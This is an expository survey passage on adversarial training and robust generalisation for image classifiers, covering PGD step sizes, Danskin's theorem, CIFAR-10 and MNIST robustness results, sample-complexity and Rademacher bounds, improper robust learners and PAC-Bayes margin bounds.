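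| Source and use | ε | α | K | Kα/ε |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurakin and colleagues, attack on ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, training on MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, training on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, testing on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Farnia and colleagues, ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 | 2.44 | 0.33 | 15 | 2 |
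| Tian and Mao, training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7/255 | 3 | 2.63 |

In training, seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by at most 14, while the CIFAR-10 box is 16 wide. A mid-range pixel value that starts in the lowest eighth of its interval therefore cannot reach the top, even if the gradient points upwards at every step. The 20-step test attack can cross the whole interval, which is one reason to expect it to be stronger than the training attack.

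Long steps, however, can make the perturbation oscillate around a peak without settling on it, as the first value did in the example, and the oscillation widens as α grows. With α = 2ε, every sign step moves each pixel value to one edge of its interval, so the attack only tests corners of the box. Short steps avoid this but need a larger K, and so more computation. Liang and colleagues note that the quality of PGD's solutions is known to be sensitive to both α and K. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

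### Danskin's theorem

The last step of the algorithm treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Earlier work on single-step attacks had found that this worked better than taking the full derivative. John Danskin's 1967 theorem shows that the omitted part of the derivative is zero when the perturbation exactly maximises the loss.

Write L(w, δ) for the loss at x + δ with weights w, and φ(w) for the adversarial loss, the maximum of L(w, δ) over the budget set. Suppose that the budget set is closed and bounded, and that L has a gradient with respect to w that varies continuously with both w and δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum at w, then φ is differentiable there and

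∇φ(w) = ∇_w L(w, δ*)

To see why, apply the chain rule to L(w, δ*(w)). Besides the term on the right, it yields the slope of L in δ multiplied by the movement of δ* as the weights change. If δ* lies inside the budget set, the slope there is zero, because δ* is a maximum. If it lies on the edge of a ball, the slope points straight outwards while δ* can only slide along the edge, so the product is zero again. (This argument assumes that δ* moves smoothly. The theorem does not need that.)

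Logistic regression allows a quick check because its adversarial loss has a closed form. Unless some weight is exactly zero, differentiating that formula gives the same answer as freezing the worst-case perturbation and differentiating the ordinary loss at the perturbed point. If a weight is zero, changing the corresponding pixel doesn't affect the loss, so many perturbations tie for worst.

When several perturbations δ tie for the maximum, the general form of the theorem says that the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest value of h·∇_w L(w, δ) among them. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations lowers the adversarial loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this corollary with a counterexample. The original proof established that φ rises along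 the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for a smooth function but can fail at a kink, and a maximum of several functions has kinks.

A model with two weights is enough to show the failure. Suppose two perturbations, A and B, are the only serious candidates, with losses

L_A = 1 + w₁ + w₂ and L_B = 1 − 3w₁ + w₂

At w = (0, 0), the losses at A and B both equal 1. If the attack returns A, whose gradient is (1, 1), training moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.1). The loss at A falls to 0.8, but the loss at B rises to 1.2, so the adversarial loss increases. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. Using B's gradient alone also raises the adversarial loss. Three quarters of A's gradient plus one quarter of B's is (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 against that lowers both losses to 0.9.

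Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method collects a finite set of adversarial examples and searches for the weighted average of their gradients that approximates the direction of steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

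Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can also cause trouble because training steps have a finite length. If B's loss in the example had started at 0.95, the same step would have raised it to 1.15.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem for losses that are convex in the weights, where the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A short enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the best ones, even when it temporarily raises the loss. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

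### When the attack misses the maximum

PGD on a neural network finds a local maximum at best, so the theorem's main condition fails. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says openly that the theorem does not strictly apply, and falls back on the observation that the training works well in practice. (ReLU units also break the smoothness condition. Mądry's group dismisses this on the grounds that the exceptional points have measure zero, so that training should never land on one.)

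Mądry and colleagues offer a partial defence. The local maximum is the highest point in some smaller region around it, and the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. If the network misclassifies the image at that maximum, training against it removes a real weakness. But the argument does not cover the rest of the budget set, where a higher maximum may stay as it is or rise.

When PGD uses sign steps and a fixed starting point, the perturbation depends on the weights only through a series of signs. A small enough change in the weights flips none of these signs, so the perturbation stays the same. The gradient computed with the perturbation frozen is therefore the true gradient of the PGD loss almost everywhere, but it does not capture the jumps that occur when a sign flips and the attack ends at a different point. Liang and colleagues warn that the weight update can be misleading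 when the inner solution is far from optimal, and note that practitioners routinely stop the attack early.

Whether any of this matters depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum, and no theorem settles that for realistic networks.

### The evidence from restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the budget set for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

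The runs ended at different points. The distances between these endpoints were about what one would expect between random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The budget set apparently contains a great many separate peaks of similar height, much as the third pixel value in the earlier example had two equally good edges.

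From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. A hundred thousand starts is also a tiny sample of a 3,072-dimensional box, and restarts of one algorithm can all miss the same maxima.

Their own accuracy figures show that small differences in loss matter. On MNIST, their network had 93.2% accuracy against 40-step PGD from one random start. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with twenty starts per image, and to 89.3% with twenty starts of 100 steps each. An image counts as a failure if any run fools the network, so for an image near the decision boundary, finding a slightly higher loss can be enough to cause a misclassification.

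Liang and colleagues later ran AutoAttack's version of PGD for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images to see when the attack finds its best point. The best step varied widely from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default stopping point. For some images, even 500 steps may have been too few.

The conjecture also concerns only attacks that use the network's own gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with a reinforcement-learning objective, which left it with small and erratic gradients. Its accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for the same architecture after ordinary training. But adversarial images made on ordinary networks still fooled it, so PGD had failed to find adversarial inputs that existed.

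### Robust accuracy in 2017

The results that made PGD training the standard method came from CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide on clean images, FGSM images or PGD images. The ℓ∞ budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the PGD test attack took 20 steps.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
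| Simple | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images appear almost perfectly robust until they are attacked with PGD, which makes them misclassify every image. They are also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues had also seen this pattern on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappears with iterated attacks, presumably because those produce more varied perturbations.

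PGD training lowers the wide network's clean accuracy by about eight points. The trained network's accuracy is 45.8% under attack and 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training. These results are from 2017, and later classifiers have done better.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network kept 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry's group tried. That is far better than any result on CIFAR-10, and the network's first layer may explain why. Only 3 of its 32 filters had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so the layer compared each pixel with a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across a well-placed threshold. This method does not work for colour photographs. When Mądry's group built these features into a network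 by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

The MNIST network's accuracy under attack also collapsed once the test budget rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Mądry and colleagues note that an earlier paper nonetheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, after testing only with FGSM.

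Network size, or capacity, affected how well PGD training worked. On MNIST the group began with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss in training. The group's explanation is that a boundary that has to avoid a whole box around every training image must bend more than one that only has to separate the images themselves. This fits the suspicion of Kurakin and colleagues that their ImageNet network was too small. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.1.

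All these accuracies were measured on test images, so they reflect any drop in accuracy between training data and new data. PGD training needs a large network to fit the attacked training images at all, but most generalisation bounds get worse as the network gets larger.

### What the extra steps cost

Each attack step needs one pass forwards through the network and one back. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch, FGM training two and K-step PGD training K + 1. Farnia and colleagues timed 40 epochs (passes through the training set) on a single graphics card, with ℓ2 attacks and CIFAR-10 images:

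| Network | Ordinary training | FGM training | 15-step PGD training | PGD relative to ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 229 s | 407 s | 2,917 s | 12.7 |
| ResNet | 315 s | not given | 2,994 s | 9.5 |
| Inception | 632 s | not given | 9,994 s | 15.8 |
| One hidden layer | 22 s | 25 s | 79 s | 3.6 |

For AlexNet, the single FGM step added 178 seconds and the fifteen PGD steps added about 179 seconds each, so the added time is almost exactly proportional to the number of steps. Each step takes somewhat less time than a full training update, probably because the attack does not need gradients for the weights. At the same rate, seven-step training, as on Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks, would take a little over six times as long as ordinary training. For the smallest network, fixed overheads obscure much of the difference.

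Testing can take even more computation per image. An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs 2,000 gradients for every test image, but researchers need to run it only once, after training.

You and Lee still describe adversarial training of this kind as the most common defence, and cite its running time as the reason for the many attempts to use a single step instead. Those attempts have to avoid the result in the CIFAR-10 table, where single-step training gave 95.1% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another.

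## How much more data robust learning needs, from 2018

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Under attack, its accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. On MNIST this gap was small. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the attack caused most of its errors on attacked test images.

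Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 images are enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy. The distribution of photographs has no known formula, so they studied two artificial distributions for which they could work out how many examples a learner needs.

### Two Gaussian clouds

In their main model, each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are

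x = yθ + σg

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know and the entries of g are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The examples form two round clouds, centred on θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ may grow with the dimension, up to c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

One labelled example is then enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. Take w = yx from that single example, and label new points by the sign of w·x. If the training example had noise g and a new example from the positive class has noise g′, the score is

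w·x = θ·θ + σ(θ·g + θ·g′) + σ²(g·g′)

The first term is exactly d, because the evidence from the d numbers adds up. The noise in the other two terms mostly cancels. The middle term is typically around σ√d, which is much smaller than d, and the last is typically around σ²√d, or c²d, which is also smaller than d if c is small.

An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression. When σ is well above 1, most of w is noise, and ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd. The attack therefore outweighs the signal d once ε exceeds roughly 1.25/σ, a threshold that shrinks as the dimension grows. The noise in w barely affects ordinary predictions because it is unrelated to the noise in a new example, but an attacker who knows w can align the perturbation with that noise.

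More examples help because averaging yx over n of them divides the noise in w by √n. The attack fails once n exceeds a number proportional to ε²σ², or to ε²√d at the highest allowed noise level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples suffice for a robust error of 1% if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 1/4, that is 222 examples.

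The constants in this theorem are generous. For a more direct calculation, keep d = 3,072, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and set σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. The averaging classifier then typically has these error rates:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 26% |
| 9 | below 0.01% | 0.3% |

A different algorithm cannot do much better as the dimension grows. Suppose the entries of θ are themselves independent standard normal draws. Then any learning algorithm, with any amount of computing power, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, practically a coin toss, whenever

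n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln d)

The proof considers everything a learner could know about θ after n examples. Its remaining uncertainty is a Gaussian distribution centred on

m = (n/(σ² + n)) · (average of yx)

To the learner, a new positive example comes from a cloud centred on m, and a new negative one from an equally wide cloud centred on −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred at the origin, and no classifier can tell them apart. The entries of m are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size, which is small when there are few examples. The logarithm appears because the largest of d such entries is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one.

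This attacker needs only one perturbation per class and does not have to know which classifier it is attacking. The model therefore reproduces Szegedy and others' observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The lower bound is best read as a scaling law. At d = 3,072, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, it comes to about 0.06 examples, which is too small to rule anything out. If σ keeps growing as d^(1/4), the bound first exceeds one example at about 2.7 million dimensions. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithm and constants, so together the two theorems establish that a hundred times as many dimensions require roughly ten times as many examples.

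Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not apply to real images. Real images may be much less noisy than the model's data. An algorithm also has to work only for the distribution of real photographs, whereas the bound averages over all directions of θ. Convolutional layers already build in some knowledge about images, and building in more might reduce the number of examples needed.

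### Black-and-white features

The second artificial distribution resembles the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST. Each entry xᵢ is +1 or −1 and equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where θ is now an unknown pattern of +1s and −1s. With 784 entries, as in an MNIST image, τ = 0.233 is enough for a classifier trained on a single example to have at most 1% ordinary error. Each pixel then matches the pattern of its class about 73% of the time.

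Here too, linear classifiers need more data to be robust. For budgets below 3τ, they need a number of examples proportional to at least ε²d/ln d. The relevant budgets shrink along with τ, as d^(−1/4), so this is again about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. For budgets above 3τ, which is 0.70 in the MNIST-sized case, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, even with unlimited data.

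A slightly non-linear classifier does not need the extra data. It replaces each input entry with its sign and then applies the linear classifier learned from one example. A change smaller than 1 cannot flip the sign of +1 or −1, so this step removes the perturbation. The robust error is at most 1% for every ε below 1.

When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust, even though the layer reduced the range of functions the network could represent. Mądry's group had found similar thresholds in the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, adding a thresholding layer made no significant difference.

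They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. That alone is weak evidence, since almost any harder task needs more data to reach the same score. The SVHN results are more informative because extra images kept improving accuracy under attack well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

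### Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers

The Gaussian lower bound covers every algorithm but only one kind of distribution. Rademacher complexity allows the opposite, a statement about every distribution but only one class of functions. For a class H and a sample z₁, …, zₙ it is

R(H) = (1/n) · E[ sup over h in H of (s₁h(z₁) + … + sₙh(zₙ)) ]

where s₁, …, sₙ are independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability ½, and E averages over them. The signs play the role of random labels. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s on the sample has complexity 1.

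This R can serve as the complexity term in the earlier generalisation bound, though the bound's last term becomes about three times as large because R is computed from the sample. The bound also holds for the adversarial loss, provided R is the complexity of the class of adversarial losses. The question is how much larger the attack makes R.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, answered it for linear classifiers. They limited the weights by ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |wᵢ|ᵖ. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. Substituting this into the definition of R shows that the attack adds at most

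(ε/n) · E|s₁ + … + sₙ| · (largest possible ‖w‖₁)

A sum of n random signs has an average size of at most √n. The largest ‖w‖₁ that the constraint permits is W·d^(1−1/p), which occurs when all the weights have the same size. This is where the dimension enters:

R(adversarial) ≤ R(ordinary) + εW·d^(1−1/p) / √n

Yin and colleagues also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one, and at least a constant times the extra term. A better proof therefore could not remove the dimension factor, which is √d for an ℓ2 constraint on the weights and disappears for an ℓ1 constraint.

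Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh independently found a similar upper bound in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018), without the matching lower bound. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri then covered attacks in any ℓr norm in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020), and halved the extra term. Their dimension factor is d^(1−1/r−1/p), or 1 when that exponent is negative:

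| Constraint on the weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | d | √d |

The ℓ1 constraint helps less than the table suggests. A weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 that spreads its weight evenly over 3,072 pixel values has an ℓ1 norm of about 55. An ℓ1 constraint has to allow W = 55 to include this vector, and the extra term is then as large as under the ℓ2 constraint. The ℓ1 constraint therefore helps only if a classifier with a few large weights is accurate enough.

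The dimension factor also probably explains little of the 50-point gap on real images. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the ordinary complexity is roughly W/√n times the typical length of an input, and the attack adds at most W/√n times ε√d, the length of the largest perturbation. For CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, that perturbation has length 1.74. An image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 28. The attack therefore raises the complexity of a linear classifier by less than a tenth.

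Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images resized to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels. The gap grew with the number of pixels, as the bound implies. But they rescaled the pixel values to keep the length of each image vector fixed, so each fourfold increase in pixels halved the values while ε stayed the same. This made the attack stronger relative to the image. In real photographs, pixel values don't shrink as resolution rises, so both terms of the bound grow together.

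In the same experiments, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network under PGD. These results concern only the gap, which a penalty can also shrink by worsening the fit to the training data.

Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for neural networks with ReLU units. If the product of the layers' spectral norms may be as large as r, the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at least a constant times rε√(d/n). Comparable upper bounds for unattacked networks depend only logarithmically on the dimension. High complexity means that some function in the class has a large generalisation gap, but the network found by training may still generalise well.

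Upper bounds were harder to prove for networks, because the adversarial loss no longer has a closed form. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replaced the loss with a surrogate, a larger quantity computable by semidefinite programming. Their bound has no explicit dimension factor if the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights is bounded. Khim and Loh used a different surrogate, the "tree transform", and treated only two-class problems.

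*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that surrogate-loss bounds of this type do not control the robust generalisation gap. They bound the adversarial error on new data by the surrogate loss on the training data. If the surrogate loss is far above the true adversarial loss, the bound is correct but does not show how large the gap is. Later work on bounds for deep networks had to address this problem.

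### Learners that step outside the class

In classical learning theory, a class of binary classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension V is finite. V is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. When V is finite, it is enough to pick the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and others that an attack does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so the same method works for linear classifiers under attack.

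Choosing the member of a class with the lowest adversarial error on the training data does not give robust learning for every class. This method is a *proper* learner, meaning that its output always belongs to the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

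The construction begins with m points far enough apart that their budget sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class picks out a subset of these points and has one flaw near each point in the subset, meaning a single point that it labels −1. It labels everything else +1. The class contains a classifier for every possible subset, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two classifiers share a flaw. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only one of them −1, and those two would share a flaw. But the class is as rich as possible in its adversarial errors, since every pattern of robust and non-robust behaviour on the m points occurs in it.

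Now suppose that every available classifier has flaws near a third of the points, and that the data come only from the two thirds where one particular classifier has no flaws. That classifier is therefore perfectly robust on these data. If a training set covers half of those points, many classifiers have no flaw near the training examples. A proper learner has to choose one of them without information about where its other flaws are, and they may well lie near points that will appear later. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any training-set size there is a class of this type on which every proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine these classes into one that defeats proper learners whatever the amount of data.

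An *improper* learner, which may output a function outside the class, can easily avoid this problem by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers from the basic construction. At most one of them is wrong at any given point, so the vote is always +1, which is correct everywhere. The voting rule need not belong to the class.

Montasser and colleagues showed that a more elaborate voting method works for every class with finite VC dimension V and every choice of budget set, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in V. Two papers in 2026 removed this exponential dependence. The method in Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) draws many random resamples of the data, chooses a classifier with the lowest adversarial training error on each, and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly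 robust, the robust error of the vote on n training examples is at most a constant times (V + ln(1/η))/n, with probability 1 − η. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved an equally good bound with a similar method, and also proved the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Whether or not the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed matches that of ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

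Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof explains why voting succeeds where a single classifier fails. They train a separate classifier on each subset of the training data. Suppose some classifier in the class is robust on the entire training set, so that each trained classifier has zero adversarial error on its own subset. If a vote of the classifiers trained without example i is wrong at some perturbed version of i, at least half of those classifiers are wrong at that point. Every classifier trained with example i is right there, so an error at that point means that i was missing from the subset. If this happened for many examples, one could infer a great deal about each classifier's subset from its pattern of errors. But a class of VC dimension V can produce only a limited number of error patterns. Counting them shows that the vote can fail in this way on at most 60V of the training examples, however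 many there are.

This is consistent with the extra √d examples in the Gaussian model, because robustness can require more examples for a particular distribution without increasing the number needed in the worst case. The bounds of 2026 must hold for the hardest distribution, which for linear classifiers in d dimensions requires a number of examples proportional to d even without an attack. The Gaussian model is an unusually easy case, in which ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, still far fewer than d.

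Adversarial training looks for a single network of a given architecture with low adversarial loss on the training data, so it is an approximate form of the method that fails in the 2019 construction. Low training loss and a finite VC dimension are therefore not enough to justify it. The construction does not show that adversarial training fails for neural networks, because it relies on classifiers deliberately designed to have flaws that are as unpredictable as possible. If the class of adversarial error functions has a finite VC dimension, minimising the adversarial training loss works, given enough data. A guarantee for one trained network has to use some additional property of this kind, such as a limit on the size of its weights.

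The voting results don't provide a practical replacement either. They assume that the learner can minimise the adversarial error exactly, which nobody can do for a realistic network. Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, which measures how richly the input points can separate the classifiers. He proves that for some classes fewer runs can fail, no matter how much data there is. A network with millions of weights would need an enormous number of runs. Its VC dimension would also be many times larger than the number of training images in CIFAR-10, which is 50,000, so the bound would be vacuous.

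### Testing the data explanation

If a shortage of data causes the gap, more images should reduce it, and some of them may not need labels. A perturbed image fools a classifier only if the classifier was already wrong on the original or changes its answer somewhere in the budget set. Therefore

robust error ≤ ordinary error + probability that some allowed perturbation changes the answer

The last term doesn't involve the correct label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used a decomposition of this kind to train on such images, and robustness improved on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their theory also indicates that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. The Gaussian clouds make this plausible, because unlabelled points are enough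 to locate the line through the two centres, and labels are needed only to tell which class is at each end.

More data does not improve every measure of performance. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examined how the size of the training set affects the accuracy of robust models on unaltered test data. According to the summary in *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (2020), more data reduces the error when the attack used in training is weak. With a medium attack the error can fall, rise and fall again, and with a strong one it rises. Chen and others also proved that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models in performance on unaltered data. These findings do not refute the claim that more data improves robust accuracy, because they concern only unaltered data.

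Progress on CIFAR-10 has come with a great deal of added data. After improvements published in 2020 and 2021, accuracy under attack was about 80% on training images and 60% on test images, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. The gap between the two had fallen from about 50 points to 20. At least in a direct comparison with the 2018 network, most of that reduction came from lower training accuracy and the rest from better test accuracy.

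Training sets then grew a thousandfold through synthetic images. RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A copy of its CIFAR-10 table in *Initial Query*, a page on the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's website, has two methods from 2023 at the top:

| Method | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust architectural design principles | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
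| Better diffusion models | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

These were the leading results of their time and may not be the record in 2026. They are 24 points above the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues measured in 2018 with a weaker attack. Not all of the improvement is due to data, since both methods also used much larger networks.

The synthetic images complicate the data explanation. RobustBench lists both methods as using no extra data, which means that the image generators learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the classifiers. The generators therefore cannot add information about the distribution beyond what those images contain. In the Gaussian model, generating millions of synthetic points from n real ones would be just another learning algorithm, and the lower bound would still apply. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the 50,000 images were enough for much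 more robustness than the networks of 2018 achieved, so at least part of the original gap was due to how training used the data rather than a shortage of data.

More recent work supports this. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with between zero and 50 million synthetic images. It also used the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal. This raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which suggests that even 50 million synthetic images do not convey everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

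## The first bounds for networks attacked by FGM and PGD, 2018

In 2018, Farnia and colleagues proved separate generalisation bounds for deep networks under FGM and under PGD. The bounds depend on how far the trained weights of each layer can stretch its input. They led to a training method that limits this stretching, which improved accuracy under attack in most of the group's experiments.

### Stretching and margins

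The networks in these theorems alternate weight matrices with an activation function σ, which acts on each unit separately:

f_w(x) = W_d σ(W_{d−1} ⋯ σ(W₁x) ⋯)

From here on d is the number of layers, no longer the number of pixels. The output is a list with one score per class. The spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the most that the matrix Wᵢ can stretch any vector. If σ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never moves two numbers further apart, the network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most

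P = ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂

For example, if P = 2, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 can move the list of scores by a distance of at most 1.

The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin loss at γ is the share of examples with a margin of γ or less. At γ = 0 this is the error rate, with ties counted as errors. A larger γ also counts correct predictions with small margins as errors. The theorems bound the error rate on new data by the margin loss on the training data, with γ > 0, plus a complexity term.

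### From noisy weights to a bound

The proofs use a PAC-Bayes method that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro had applied to unattacked networks in 2017. The method adds random noise to the trained weights and determines how much noise the network can tolerate before its predictions change.

The distribution fixed before anyone sees the data, called the prior, is here a Gaussian centred on zero, with standard deviation ξ for every weight. The distribution over learned weights is the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise u of the same spread. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n training examples,

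error of w + u on new data ≤ error of w + u on training data + 2√(2(KL + ln(2n/η)) / (n − 1))

where both errors are averages over the noise. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2ξ²:

KL = (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²) / (2ξ²)

The Frobenius norm ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the KL divergence to a quarter, so the bound is tighter for a network that tolerates more noise.

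This inequality is about noisy networks, but the trainer wants to know about w itself. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. A margin is the difference of two scores, so it changes by less than γ/2. If w misclassifies a new example, the noisy network's margin there is below γ/2. And if the noisy network's margin on a training example is at most γ/2, the margin of w there is below γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem at margin γ/2, and keeping only the noise that satisfies the condition, gives

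error of w on new data ≤ margin loss of w at γ on training data + 4√((KL + ln(6n/η)) / (n − 1))

It remains to work out how much noise satisfies the condition. Let Uᵢ be the noise in layer i, and suppose that no input is longer than B and no ‖Uᵢ‖₂ exceeds ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d. Then

‖f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)‖₂ ≤ e·B·P·(‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_d‖₂/‖W_d‖₂)

Each layer stretches the error from the layers before it and adds an error of its own. The noise can increase a layer's stretching by a factor of up to 1 + 1/d, so the combined increase across d layers is at most a factor of e, or about 2.72.

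With h units per layer, a standard result on random matrices says that all the noise matrices have spectral norms below ξ√(2h ln(4dh)) with probability at least one half. Choosing the largest ξ that keeps the change in the scores below γ/4, and substituting it into KL, gives the ordinary bound:

error on new data ≤ training margin loss at γ + O(√((B²d²h·ln(dh)·Φ + d·ln(dn·ln M/η)) / (γ²n)))

Φ = P² · (‖W₁‖_F²/‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²/‖W_d‖₂²)

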